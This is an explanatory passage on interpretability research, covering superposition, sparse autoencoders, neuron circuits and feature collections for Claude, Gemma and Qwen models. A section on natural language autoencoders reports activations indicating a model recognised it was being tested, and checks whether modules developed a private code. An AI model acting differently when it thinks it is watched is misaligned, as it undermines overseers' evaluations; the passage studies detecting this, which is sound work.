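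Suppose the five features are whiskers, wheels, fur, books and snow, in that order around a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a dot product of 0.31, and all other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with a dot product of −0.81. The table gives the readings, before any ReLU or bias, when each active feature has an activation of 1.

| Active features | Whiskers | Wheels | Fur | Books | Snow |
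|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Whiskers and fur | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Whiskers and wheels | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |

When only whiskers are active, a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer, because every other reading is below it. When whiskers and fur are both active, the same threshold misses both and detects wheels, which aren't there. Changing the threshold wouldn't help, because the whisker and fur directions add up to 0.62 times the wheel direction. The two stored numbers are therefore the same as for a faint wheel, and no later layer could distinguish the two cases.

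How much this matters depends on how often two or more features are active at once. If five features are independent and each is active on 5 percent of inputs, about 20 percent of inputs have exactly one active feature and only 2.3 percent have two or more. If each is active on half of inputs, 81 percent have two or more.

The ReLU is essential to the trade. For a version of the network without it, Elhage and colleagues write the loss as roughly

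Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first part falls when the network stores a feature, and the second rises when directions overlap. In this version, storing more features than there are dimensions never pays. With the ReLU, if one feature is active at 1, the overlap costs only

Σ Iⱼ max(0, wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)²

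A negative dot product such as −0.81 now causes no error, and a small negative bias can remove a small positive dot product such as 0.31. The trained pentagons have slightly negative biases, and their directions are slightly longer to make up for what the biases subtract.

The last row of the table shows that the arrangement of features matters too. Whiskers and wheels have neighbouring directions, so they raise each other's readings without causing a false detection. A network that sees many cats would do better to put whiskers next to fur. Elhage and colleagues found similar arrangements when they made some features occur together. The networks gave these features perpendicular directions if there was room and neighbouring directions if there wasn't. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions. This fits the car signal in InceptionV1, which shares neurons with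 dogs rather than with something like roads.

### From shared directions to shared neurons

The pentagon shows how directions can overlap, but not why neurons become polysemantic. Its two stored numbers have no ReLU of their own, so rotating the whole pentagon would not change the output, and there is no reason for any feature to line up with an axis. A transformer's residual stream is similar. In a layer of neurons, however, each number passes through its own activation function, which makes the axes special and can make features more likely to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis.

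Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another version, with a ReLU on the hidden numbers, to store up to ten features in five neurons. When each feature was active at least half the time, every neuron responded to a single feature. When each was active 12 percent of the time, one neuron still responded to a single feature, while the other four shared six. At 8 percent or less, all five neurons were polysemantic. So the same network can contain both kinds of neuron, as InceptionV1 does with its curve detectors and 4e:55. These results come from the best of 1,000 training runs for each setting, and they say it is very unclear how far the results apply to real networks.

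The toy networks also became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples when superposition increased. Because feature directions overlap, an attacker can change the reading of one feature by slightly changing many others. This could explain some of the imperceptible patterns that fool image classifiers, although Elhage and colleagues hesitate to say how many.

Polysemantic neurons can also form without superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give the example of a network with a single neuron that is either on or off. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, which determines the next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the network predicts perfectly when A is present and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both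 A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, even though the layer doesn't store the four features in recoverable form. When Bricken and colleagues trained language models that allowed very few neurons to be active at once, they eliminated superposition but still didn't get neurons with clear meanings.

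### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

If a layer uses superposition, researchers have to find its features' directions without knowing what the features are or how many there are. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, whose own weights stay fixed. Its encoder turns the layer's activations x into a longer list f of candidate feature activations:

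f = max(0, Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

Its decoder then rebuilds the original activations by adding up the candidates' directions d₁, d₂, …, each of length 1:

x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights Wₑ, the directions and the biases bₑ and b_d to reduce

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the researcher chooses its strength, λ.

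The penalty is necessary because there are more candidates than neurons, so many combinations can rebuild the same activations. Suppose an autoencoder has learned the five directions of the pentagon, and the input activates whiskers at 1. The decoder can reproduce the input exactly with whiskers at 1, or with wheels and snow at 1.62 each. The correct answer has the lower penalty, because its activations add up to 1 rather than 3.24. But if whiskers and fur are both active at 1, wheels alone at 0.62 gives the same point, and this wrong answer has a lower penalty than the correct activations, which add up to 2. Sparse autoencoders therefore depend on the same assumption as superposition, that few interfering features are active together.

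Bricken and colleagues avoided stronger algorithms for finding sparse combinations, partly because these might recover features that the model itself cannot access. They used an encoder with one set of weights and a ReLU, which is about as powerful as the layers it is meant to explain.

"Towards Monosemanticity" describes autoencoders trained on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model. One of the 4,096 features in the main autoencoder responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13 percent of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98 percent of those on which its activation was above 5. No single neuron responded nearly as specifically to Arabic script, so someone who examined the neurons one at a time would have missed the feature. Its direction has weights with an absolute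 value of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity correlated most closely with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

To check whether such features were typical, one member of the team rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The ratings covered weak as well as strong activations, because polysemantic neurons can seem to have one meaning when people see only the strongest examples. A score above 8 meant that an item was fairly easy to interpret. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means the rater couldn't suggest what the typical neuron responded to. Ratings from one team member are weak evidence, but automated ratings by a language model were also higher for features.

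The method works the same way on images. In a vision transformer, x is the activation vector of one patch, so researchers can plot each feature's activation across the patches as a heat map. Kim, Kim and colleagues obtained their features for corners and animal foreheads this way. In a language model, x is the activation vector of one token. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) shows a map of 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. Many of these features concern programming. Researchers can also use the decoder to steer a model, for example by raising a "cats" feature and passing the rebuilt activations to the next layer.

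### Choosing the number of features and the penalty

Researchers choose the number of candidate features and the strength of the penalty, and neither has an obviously correct value. More candidates usually allow a better reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues measured reconstruction quality by replacing the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's version. They compared the resulting damage to the model's predictions with the damage from removing the activations altogether. The reconstruction preserved 79 percent of the MLP's benefit with 4,096 candidates, and 94.5 percent with 131,072 candidates and the same penalty.

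Larger autoencoders also divide features more finely. With 512 candidates, one feature responded to base64, a code that represents computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 there were three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that decode to ordinary text. With 16,384 there were even more. The number of features an autoencoder finds therefore isn't a count of the features in the model. Bricken and colleagues think a small set can summarize a larger one, in which case the exact number matters less. Some candidates are useless, such as the 168 of the 4,096 that never activated on 100 million examples.

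A stronger penalty leaves fewer features active on each input, which makes the result easier to read but less accurate. The penalty also makes the activations too small. If a single feature has a true activation of 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, where f is the autoencoder's activation and λ is the strength of the penalty. This loss is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, so a λ of 0.2 reduces the activation to 0.9 even when the autoencoder has found exactly the right direction.

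TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty. They keep only the k largest activations for each input and set the rest to zero, so the researcher fixes the number of active features directly. The disadvantage is that a blank wall gets as many features as a crowded street. Matryoshka autoencoders, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, address the splitting of features. They must rebuild the activations several times, first with a small set of candidates and then with larger sets that include it:

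loss = |x − x̂₁|² + |x − x̂₂|² + …

where x̂₁ uses, say, the first 1,000 candidates and x̂₂ the first 4,000, with a limit on how many are active. The first set has to do a reasonable job alone, which encourages it to keep broad features, such as one for animals, while later candidates add detail.

### Small circuits of plain neurons

Neurons can still be a good unit for tracing an answer, even when they are polysemantic. A circuit is a set of neurons or features that together produce a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found circuits of neurons in language models that were as small and accurate as circuits of autoencoder features.

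Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", a model should give "does" a higher logit than "do". The team ranked the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their contribution to this difference. They then set all but the top neurons to their average activations and measured how much of the difference remained. They also replaced only the top neurons, which should remove the difference if the circuit is complete. About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect results in both experiments. The team chose the neurons on one set of sentences and tested them on another, though all the sentences followed a few simple templates.

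Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoder features partly because they measured the MLP's outputs instead of its neurons' activations. An MLP computes these activations, then mixes them using another set of weights before adding the result to the residual stream. The mixed values don't pass through an activation function, so there is no reason to expect them to line up with features. Using the activations from before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating contributions closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features. It replaces integrated gradients with a single backward pass that treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for a given input.

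Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Turning down the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. In most of 50 similar questions, steering a single neuron was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

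This weakens the case for using autoencoders to trace circuits, especially since neurons are part of the model and involve no reconstruction error. The test shows that few neurons matter for one task, which isn't strong evidence against superposition. One of the 200 neurons that matter for grammar can still respond to unrelated things in other texts, just as 4e:55 could help to recognise a cat and also respond to cars. The short list for Dallas also depended on people choosing the neurons whose descriptions made sense, and the team removed 12 neurons from its circuits by hand. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

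### Features that lie on a curve

Sparse autoencoders also assume that each feature has one direction and that a larger activation means more of the same thing. This suits whiskers better than it suits a quantity such as an angle or a count. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. If lines hold 50 characters and the current one has 42, there is room for a space and "tin" but not for a space and "aluminum". The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute the character count from their lengths.

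When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needs about six dimensions. The model therefore doesn't store the count along a single direction, even though a weighted sum of the activations explains 98.5 percent of the variation in the count. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, on which neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart, and a separate perpendicular direction for every count, which would use up 150 dimensions.

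To test whether the model uses the curve, the team erased those six dimensions. This made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens. They also replaced the part of the activations that encodes the count with the average for a different count, which changed whether the model broke the line. Attention compares the count with the line width by rotating one curve until it lines up with the other at a certain offset, which shows how close the end of the line is.

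An autoencoder-like method divided the same curve into ten features, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths give the position between them. InceptionV1's curve detectors divide up angles similarly. Gurnee and colleagues consider both descriptions valid, but the ten features break one simple quantity into many pieces and make it harder to follow how the model uses it. The curve is a simpler description, but it is difficult to find without already knowing what quantity to look for.

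An autoencoder can also use too many features to represent a curve. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained autoencoders on points from a plain circle and found that they could keep reducing their loss by dividing the circle among dozens of features. In a real model, this could leave fewer features for rare properties, though the circle experiment doesn't show that this happens.

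### Features that reinforce or change one another

Interference is mostly a nuisance in the pentagon, but Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that it can help when features often occur together. They trained small autoencoders, similar to those of Elhage and colleagues, to record which of 10,000 common words appear in passages from Wikipedia. The networks had to compress these 10,000 yes-or-no values into 200 to 1,000 numbers.

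Words that occur together ended up with overlapping directions. For example, "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", which is usually correct because passages that mention one often mention the other. The 12 months formed a circle in calendar order, and words such as "summer" lay in the direction of the months they accompany. If a passage mentions every month, their effects on "Christmas" cancel out. The standard account of superposition didn't explain the circle of months that earlier researchers had found in real language models. Prieto and colleagues offer an explanation based only on which words occur together, but they demonstrate it in networks far simpler than a language model.

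Even so, these features still add up. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that some information lies in combinations that no sum can capture. "Fire" with "hearth" suggests comfort, while "fire" with "forest" suggests danger, and neither meaning belongs to "fire" alone. Claflin trained a TopK autoencoder with 50,000 features on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict what the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. The second model used both a weighted sum of the features and terms that multiply features in pairs:

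error ≈ b + Σ wᵢfᵢ + Σ vᵢvⱼfᵢfⱼ

Here wᵢ and vᵢ are learned weights, and the last sum (in simplified form) runs over pairs of features. The product of two features is zero unless both are active, so it can represent an effect that neither has alone.

The second model removed 23.4 percent of the remaining error, with the weighted sum accounting for 95.5 percent of that correction and the products for 4.5 percent. Training everything together gave a larger improvement, again mostly from the weighted sum. Claflin also measured how far the language model's output probabilities moved when reconstructed activations replaced the real ones. The weighted sum reduced this shift by 50.9 percent, and adding the products brought the reduction to 51.9 percent. The weighted sum therefore produced nearly all of the improvement in this one layer of one model. But products of pairs are only one way for features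 to interact, and a larger autoencoder might have achieved part of the weighted sum's gain without a second model.

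## What do the features of a language model stand for?

The features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a language model depend on which layer the activations come from. In the first layer, the residual stream at each token holds little more than the token's identity. By the last layer, it has become a prediction of the next token. The layers in between add information inferred from the earlier text, and researchers usually look there for features with abstract meanings.

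### Two meanings of "cat", layer by layer

On Linux and similar systems, "cat" is also a command that prints the contents of a file. In the sentences "The vet weighed my cat" and "To print the file, type cat", the words before "cat" show which meaning is intended. This order matters because these models process text from left to right, so the activations at "cat" can't depend on later text.

In both sentences the computation starts from the same numbers. The model has a table with one vector per token, and as *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) explains with the word "bank", the starting vector is the same whatever the word means. Later layers give the two occurrences different vectors. (Many tokenizers treat "cat" after a space and "cat" at the start of a line as different tokens, so on a real command line the numbers may differ from the outset.)

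One of the first things a language model does is join pieces of words. A tokenizer might split "caterpillar" into "cat", "erp" and "illar". *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examined this step in twelve language models. A few attention heads carry a weak signal from the preceding token to the last piece of the word, where an MLP combines it with that piece's own vector. Most of this happens in the first 6 to 30 percent of the layers. The model therefore represents the whole word at its last piece, "illar", and never at "cat".

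The earlier text also has to settle which meaning applies. To find out where this happens, the researchers behind *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gave a Claude model artificially ambiguous words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of the starting vectors of two countries, A and B:

mixture = α e_A + (1 − α) e_B

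At each layer they measured how far the activations h had moved along the line from the activations for B alone to those for A alone:

share = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers, it rose smoothly with α, so a 60–40 mixture stayed roughly a 60–40 mixture. From about a third of the way through the model, it was usually near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at some value of α. This suggests that one interpretation of an ambiguous word usually dominates by that depth, although an ordinary word such as "cat" may behave differently because it doesn't start as a mixture of two tokens.

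Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied real ambiguous words in three models of very different sizes. One was "mouse", the animal or the computer device, which is close to the case of the two cats. At every layer they compared the word's vectors in the two contexts, and also the next-token probabilities, P and Q, that those vectors would give if the model stopped there. The measure for the probabilities was the KL divergence:

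D(P, Q) = Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

Suppose the model assigns "and" a probability of 90 percent and "notes" 10 percent after the pet sentence, and the reverse after the command. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76, compared with 0 for identical predictions.

In all three models, the vectors differed most in the middle layers and then became more alike, while the predictions differed most at the end. Two late vectors can therefore be similar and still lead to different next words. The sentences weren't ideal, though. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the clue to the meaning of "bank" comes after the word, so it can't have affected the activations there. Some of the measured difference must come from other things, such as the preceding words.

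### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues had found features in a model with a single layer, and it wasn't clear that the method would work on a large one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in that layer's activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 12 million features activated at least once on a sample of 10 million tokens, and the other 65 percent never did.

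The table shows the range of features they found. The tone example comes from Anthropic's summary of the same work, and the style example comes from the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a more recent set of autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen models.

| Kind of feature | What one example responds to |
|---|---|
| Single word | "alone" |
| Grammar | "be" in "want to be" and similar phrases |
| Position | a particular place in a list, whatever the item |
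| Topic | brain science, including books and courses |
| Person | Rosalind Franklin |
| Country | Rwanda, including descriptions of it |
| Code | errors in a program |
| Emotion | sadness |
| Tone | gushing praise |
| Style | classical Chinese |

Labels like these can be too broad or too narrow, but testing a feature on different inputs can help correct its label. The code-error feature, for example, was active on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, so it might have been a detector for typing errors. But it was inactive on misspelled English prose, and active on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on division by zero. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad variety of code errors, though probably not all of them.

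For four features with simple labels, the researchers also had a stronger Claude model rate how well about 1,000 activating texts per feature fitted the label. Texts that activated a feature strongly almost always fitted its label, but those that activated it weakly often didn't. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers had picked these four features because they were easy to interpret, but randomly chosen features also did better than randomly chosen neurons. They found it much harder to measure how reliably a feature activates whenever its subject comes up.

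The most active features weren't usually the ones that mattered most for the answer, much as Melander and colleagues later found in image classifiers. For example, given the start of a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the model correctly continues with "Sacramento". When features were ablated one at a time, those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers (Bryant's team) had the largest effects. But the Lakers feature was the 70th most active, and three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked", because other prompts gave less clear results.

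### Other languages, images and neighbouring features

The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to mentions of the bridge in languages other than English. The team took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, and removed any English in brackets. This feature had the highest average activation in every case. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. This is good evidence that the feature stands for the bridge and not for a string of letters. Other features are more tied to a particular form. Features for Python syntax carried over partly to Java, a related language, but not to Haskell, a more distant one.

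Features with related meanings also tend to have similar directions. Features for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco are near the bridge feature, followed by ones for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite, and then, further away, ones for tourist attractions such as the Isle of Skye. Features for difficult trade-offs, opposing principles and guilt are near a feature for inner conflict. Meaning needn't be the only cause of this closeness, since Prieto and colleagues showed in small networks that training can give words overlapping directions just because they occur together.

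As in the one-layer model, larger autoencoders divided subjects more finely. The smallest of the three had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. The model could list every London borough, but even in the largest autoencoder the team found features for only about 60 percent of them.

Whether a subject gets its own feature depends largely on how often it appears in the text. A chemical element, city, animal or food had an even chance of getting its own feature when its share of the text was slightly below 1 divided by the number of working features. With 12 million working features, that share is roughly one appearance in 12 million tokens. Several broader features together may still represent a rarer subject.

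### Public collections of features

Anthropic doesn't release the weights of its Claude models, so outside researchers mostly study features in open models. Google DeepMind (2024) published Gemma Scope, with more than 400 autoencoders and 30 million features for two of its Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind (2025) then announced *Gemma Scope 2*, a larger collection that covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters. Making it required storing about 110 petabytes of data.

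*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes autoencoders for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in every layer, with sizes from about 16,000 to 1 million features. The collection also includes transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input using a few features at a time. This makes it easier to trace how one feature leads to another. In the post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team says it has "deprioritized fundamental research" on tools like sparse autoencoders, but still expects these tools to be useful to others.

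Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* followed in May 2026. It covers every layer of seven models, with 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer and either 50 or 100 active on each token. Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up individual features, also lists feature sets for OpenAI's gpt-oss and for Olmo 3. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* covers a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters.

### The cat group in text

Neuronpedia has a page for a cat feature from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers. A language model labeled the feature "phrases related to cats and their characteristics". It is active on 0.038 percent of tokens, or about one in 2,600.

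The page lists the next tokens whose logits the feature's direction raises or lowers most.

| Raised | Effect | Lowered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.36 | puppy | −0.16 |
| cats | 0.34 | pup | −0.16 |
| Cat | 0.34 | horse | −0.15 |
| 猫 (Chinese for "cat") | 0.28 | dog | −0.14 |

These numbers are like the weights from features to classes in the worked example for images, though here 12 more layers follow and can change the effect. This feature lowers the score for "dog", whereas the invented whisker feature slightly raised it. The Chinese character suggests that the direction relates to cats and not just to the English word.

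The page has no example texts, so the label is hard to check. The feature could respond to a passage about purring that never mentions a cat, or only to the word "cat". It could also respond to the computer command `cat`. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy* (2026) found that 18 to 36 percent of the features it examined did not separate different senses of the same word. One feature in GPT-2 had similar activations across the senses of 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "cell".

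The rest of the cat group would plausibly consist of features for pets, animal body parts such as paws, and feline behaviour such as purring. A small autoencoder might combine some of these, as the words "and their characteristics" in the label suggest. In a documented example, the five features most active on the word "Bridge" in "Golden Gate Bridge" stood for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks. The word "cat" would probably activate a similar mixture of features for the animal, the word and broader categories.

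There is also evidence that text activates related ideas it hasn't mentioned. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token later. When "shark" was the only word so far in a list, the most active directions included those for "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean". The word "cat" might similarly activate the direction for "whiskers".

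In an image classifier, the whisker channel helps the network reach the answer "cat". In text, the word "cat" has often appeared already, and a language model's features help determine what comes next. These features also respond to mentions of cats when no cat is present. The sentence "We have never owned a cat" would probably activate the cat feature, but a photograph of that family's empty sofa would not activate an image classifier's whisker channel. In a model that accepts both text and images, one feature can respond to both. If Claude 3 Sonnet has a cat feature like its bridge feature, it would respond to both the sentence and a photograph of a cat.

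### Describing a whole activation in a paragraph

A list of active features doesn't show how they relate. If the features for "Russian" and "English" are both active, the text might be about translation, or it might be written in English by a Russian. A natural language autoencoder instead describes the whole activation vector in a short text, which can include such relations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained these autoencoders for several Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

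The method uses two modules, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation vector in the place where a token's vector would normally go, and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the vector. The score for an original vector h and its reconstruction ĥ is the share of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

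Here h̄ is the average activation vector, so always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense because the model had never read such a vector as input. The team had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and write what a language model might be processing at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Next, they used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor kept learning from the new descriptions. The final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

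This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the modules could in principle have developed a private code. To test for this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the information seems to be mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Some descriptions of Claude's activations led to discoveries that the team could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the answer began, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker of English. This led the team to look for and find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. *Qwen-Scope* reports a similar fault in a Qwen model,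 where a Chinese-language feature was highly active when Chinese appeared in an English answer. Unlike that feature, the descriptions of Claude's activations also pointed to a cause.

In another case, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit", before the model had written the next line. The team changed the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The new line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

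Safety testers want to know whether a model's activations show signs that it is in a test, even if its answer doesn't mention one. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions of the activations showed such signs on 26 percent of problems from a well-known coding test, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. The descriptions also changed in the expected direction when the researchers made test questions more realistic. This supports using the descriptions to compare situations, but the percentages depend on arbitrary choices, such as how many tokens to examine.

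The main weakness of the descriptions is that some details are invented. One description for the carrot rhyme included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more often right than names, quotations and other details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. False statements remained about as common throughout training even as reconstruction improved, so a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that each sentence is correct.

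Readers can't check a statement about what the model is computing against the text, as they can a false quotation. The verbalizer is a language model, so it may add a plausible inference that the activations don't contain. A sparse autoencoder is less likely to do this because it only rewrites the activations as a weighted sum of features. The verbalizer's descriptions generally agreed with the autoencoder features but were often more specific, so the features couldn't confirm every detail.

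Another limitation is that each activation vector needs a description of about 500 tokens, so the team considers it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens.

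## Which features respond when a text is framed as a fairy tale?

A text's framing is what a reader assumes about the whole text: its genre, whether its events are real or invented, its type of narrator, and its audience. "Once upon a time" signals all four, but they can vary separately. A satirical news article has the form and voice of news, but its events are invented. A picture book about digestion is for children, like a fairy tale, but is factual. A language model could therefore have a single feature for fairy tales, or a group of separate features for invented events, an old-fashioned narrator and a young audience.

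### One event told twice

Suppose a newspaper writes, "A forestry worker found a missing nine-year-old girl in woods near Brenfield on Tuesday, police said." A fairy tale could tell the same event like this: "Once upon a time a little girl lost her way in the deep, dark forest, and a poor woodcutter found her." The table lists predictions, not measurements, of how various features would behave.

| Feature | News report | Fairy tale |
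|---|---|---|
| Lost child | active | active |
| Forest | active | active |
| Rescue | active | active |
| Police, dates and place names | active | inactive |
| Statements attributed to a source | active | inactive |
| Fairy-tale framing | inactive | active from the opening onwards |

Two sentences aren't enough to find the framing feature, because the words differ as well. A feature for "woodcutter" would also be active on the second sentence and inactive on the first. A better test would tell many events both ways and calculate, for each feature f,

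framing effect = average over events of (f on the fairy tale − f on the news report)

The woodcutter feature would then show a large difference for one event and almost none for the rest. A princess feature would still score fairly well, since princesses are common in fairy tales. The test should therefore include fairy tales without princesses and news reports with them, such as the royal wedding report mentioned earlier.

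### Fairy-tale features in public collections

Two public features for Llama 3.1 8B may respond to fairy-tale framing. On Neuronpedia, feature 7427 in layer 16 has the label "references to storytelling or fairy tale motifs", and feature 1645 in layer 27 has a label about fairy-tale structures or themes involving "Once Upon a Time". The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote both labels. The first feature is active on 0.006 percent of tokens and the second on 0.011 percent. As with the cat feature from the same model, neither page has example texts to check the label against.

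The words that the features promote don't settle the question either. Feature 7427 raises unrelated tokens such as "REGARD" and "Duel", none by more than 0.16, and the tokens it lowers most, by up to 0.18, are just as unrelated. Almost any direction might produce effects of this size by chance in a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. By comparison, another feature that Neuronpedia lists for the same layer raises "story" by 0.53 and "stories" by 0.37. Neuronpedia shows that feature 1645 raises "fond" and "childhood", which would suit a fairy tale, but only by 0.15, no more than it raises fragments like "ROID" and "andal".

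The labels could still be right, since later layers can change a feature's effect. A later layer could combine a fairy-tale signal with the words "the frog" to raise the score of "spoke", even if the signal alone didn't raise the score of any particular word.

Features in other models have a much clearer connection to fairy tales. The table gives some of the tokens that each one raises most.

| Model and layer | Share of tokens on which it is active | Tokens it raises |
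|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.248% | fairy, fairytale, Märchen (German for "fairy tale"), Cinderella, princess |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | 0.158% | fairy, fair, fairest, FAIR, Cinderella, Märchen |
| GPT-2 small, layer 2 | 0.012% | tale, fairy, princess |

According to Neuronpedia, the Gemma 2 9B feature also makes the stem of a Russian word for "tale" more likely, so, like the cat feature, it isn't tied to English. Neuronpedia's feature for Gemma 2 2B appears to mix the idea of a fairy tale with the spelling "fair". "Fairest" might come from Snow White, but "FAIR" in capitals probably doesn't.

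These words suggest that the features respond to fairy tales as a subject rather than to fairy-tale framing. An essay about Cinderella is likely to contain the words "fairy tale", but a fairy tale seldom does. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to check whether the features are active in the middle of a tale that never mentions its genre.

Llama 3.1 8B may also have features for the news version. Neuronpedia lists a feature in layer 25 that makes "says", "said" and "according" more likely, as one would expect in an article that quotes the police. But fairy tales also contain plenty of dialogue, so a feature that makes "said" more likely may have nothing to do with news.

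### From the opening phrase to the rest of the story

Detecting the opening phrase is easier than representing the framing. According to Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small already has a feature before its first layer that raises "Once" more than any other token. No information has moved between positions by then, so this feature can't depend on the words around "Once". After one layer, Neuronpedia shows a feature labelled "Once upon a time" that raises "Upon" most, and another that raises "tale", "fairy" and "princess". One layer later, it lists a feature similar to the "fairy" one that lowers "upon". The model therefore seems to have separate features for the phrase and the subject.

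A feature for the phrase can be inactive from the fifth word onwards. A framing feature should still be active when the woodcutter appears, which means that information has to travel from the opening to later tokens. Attention makes this possible. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads. At token t, a head gives every token up to that point a weight, with the weights summing to one, and adds up what it takes from each:

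output at t = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ

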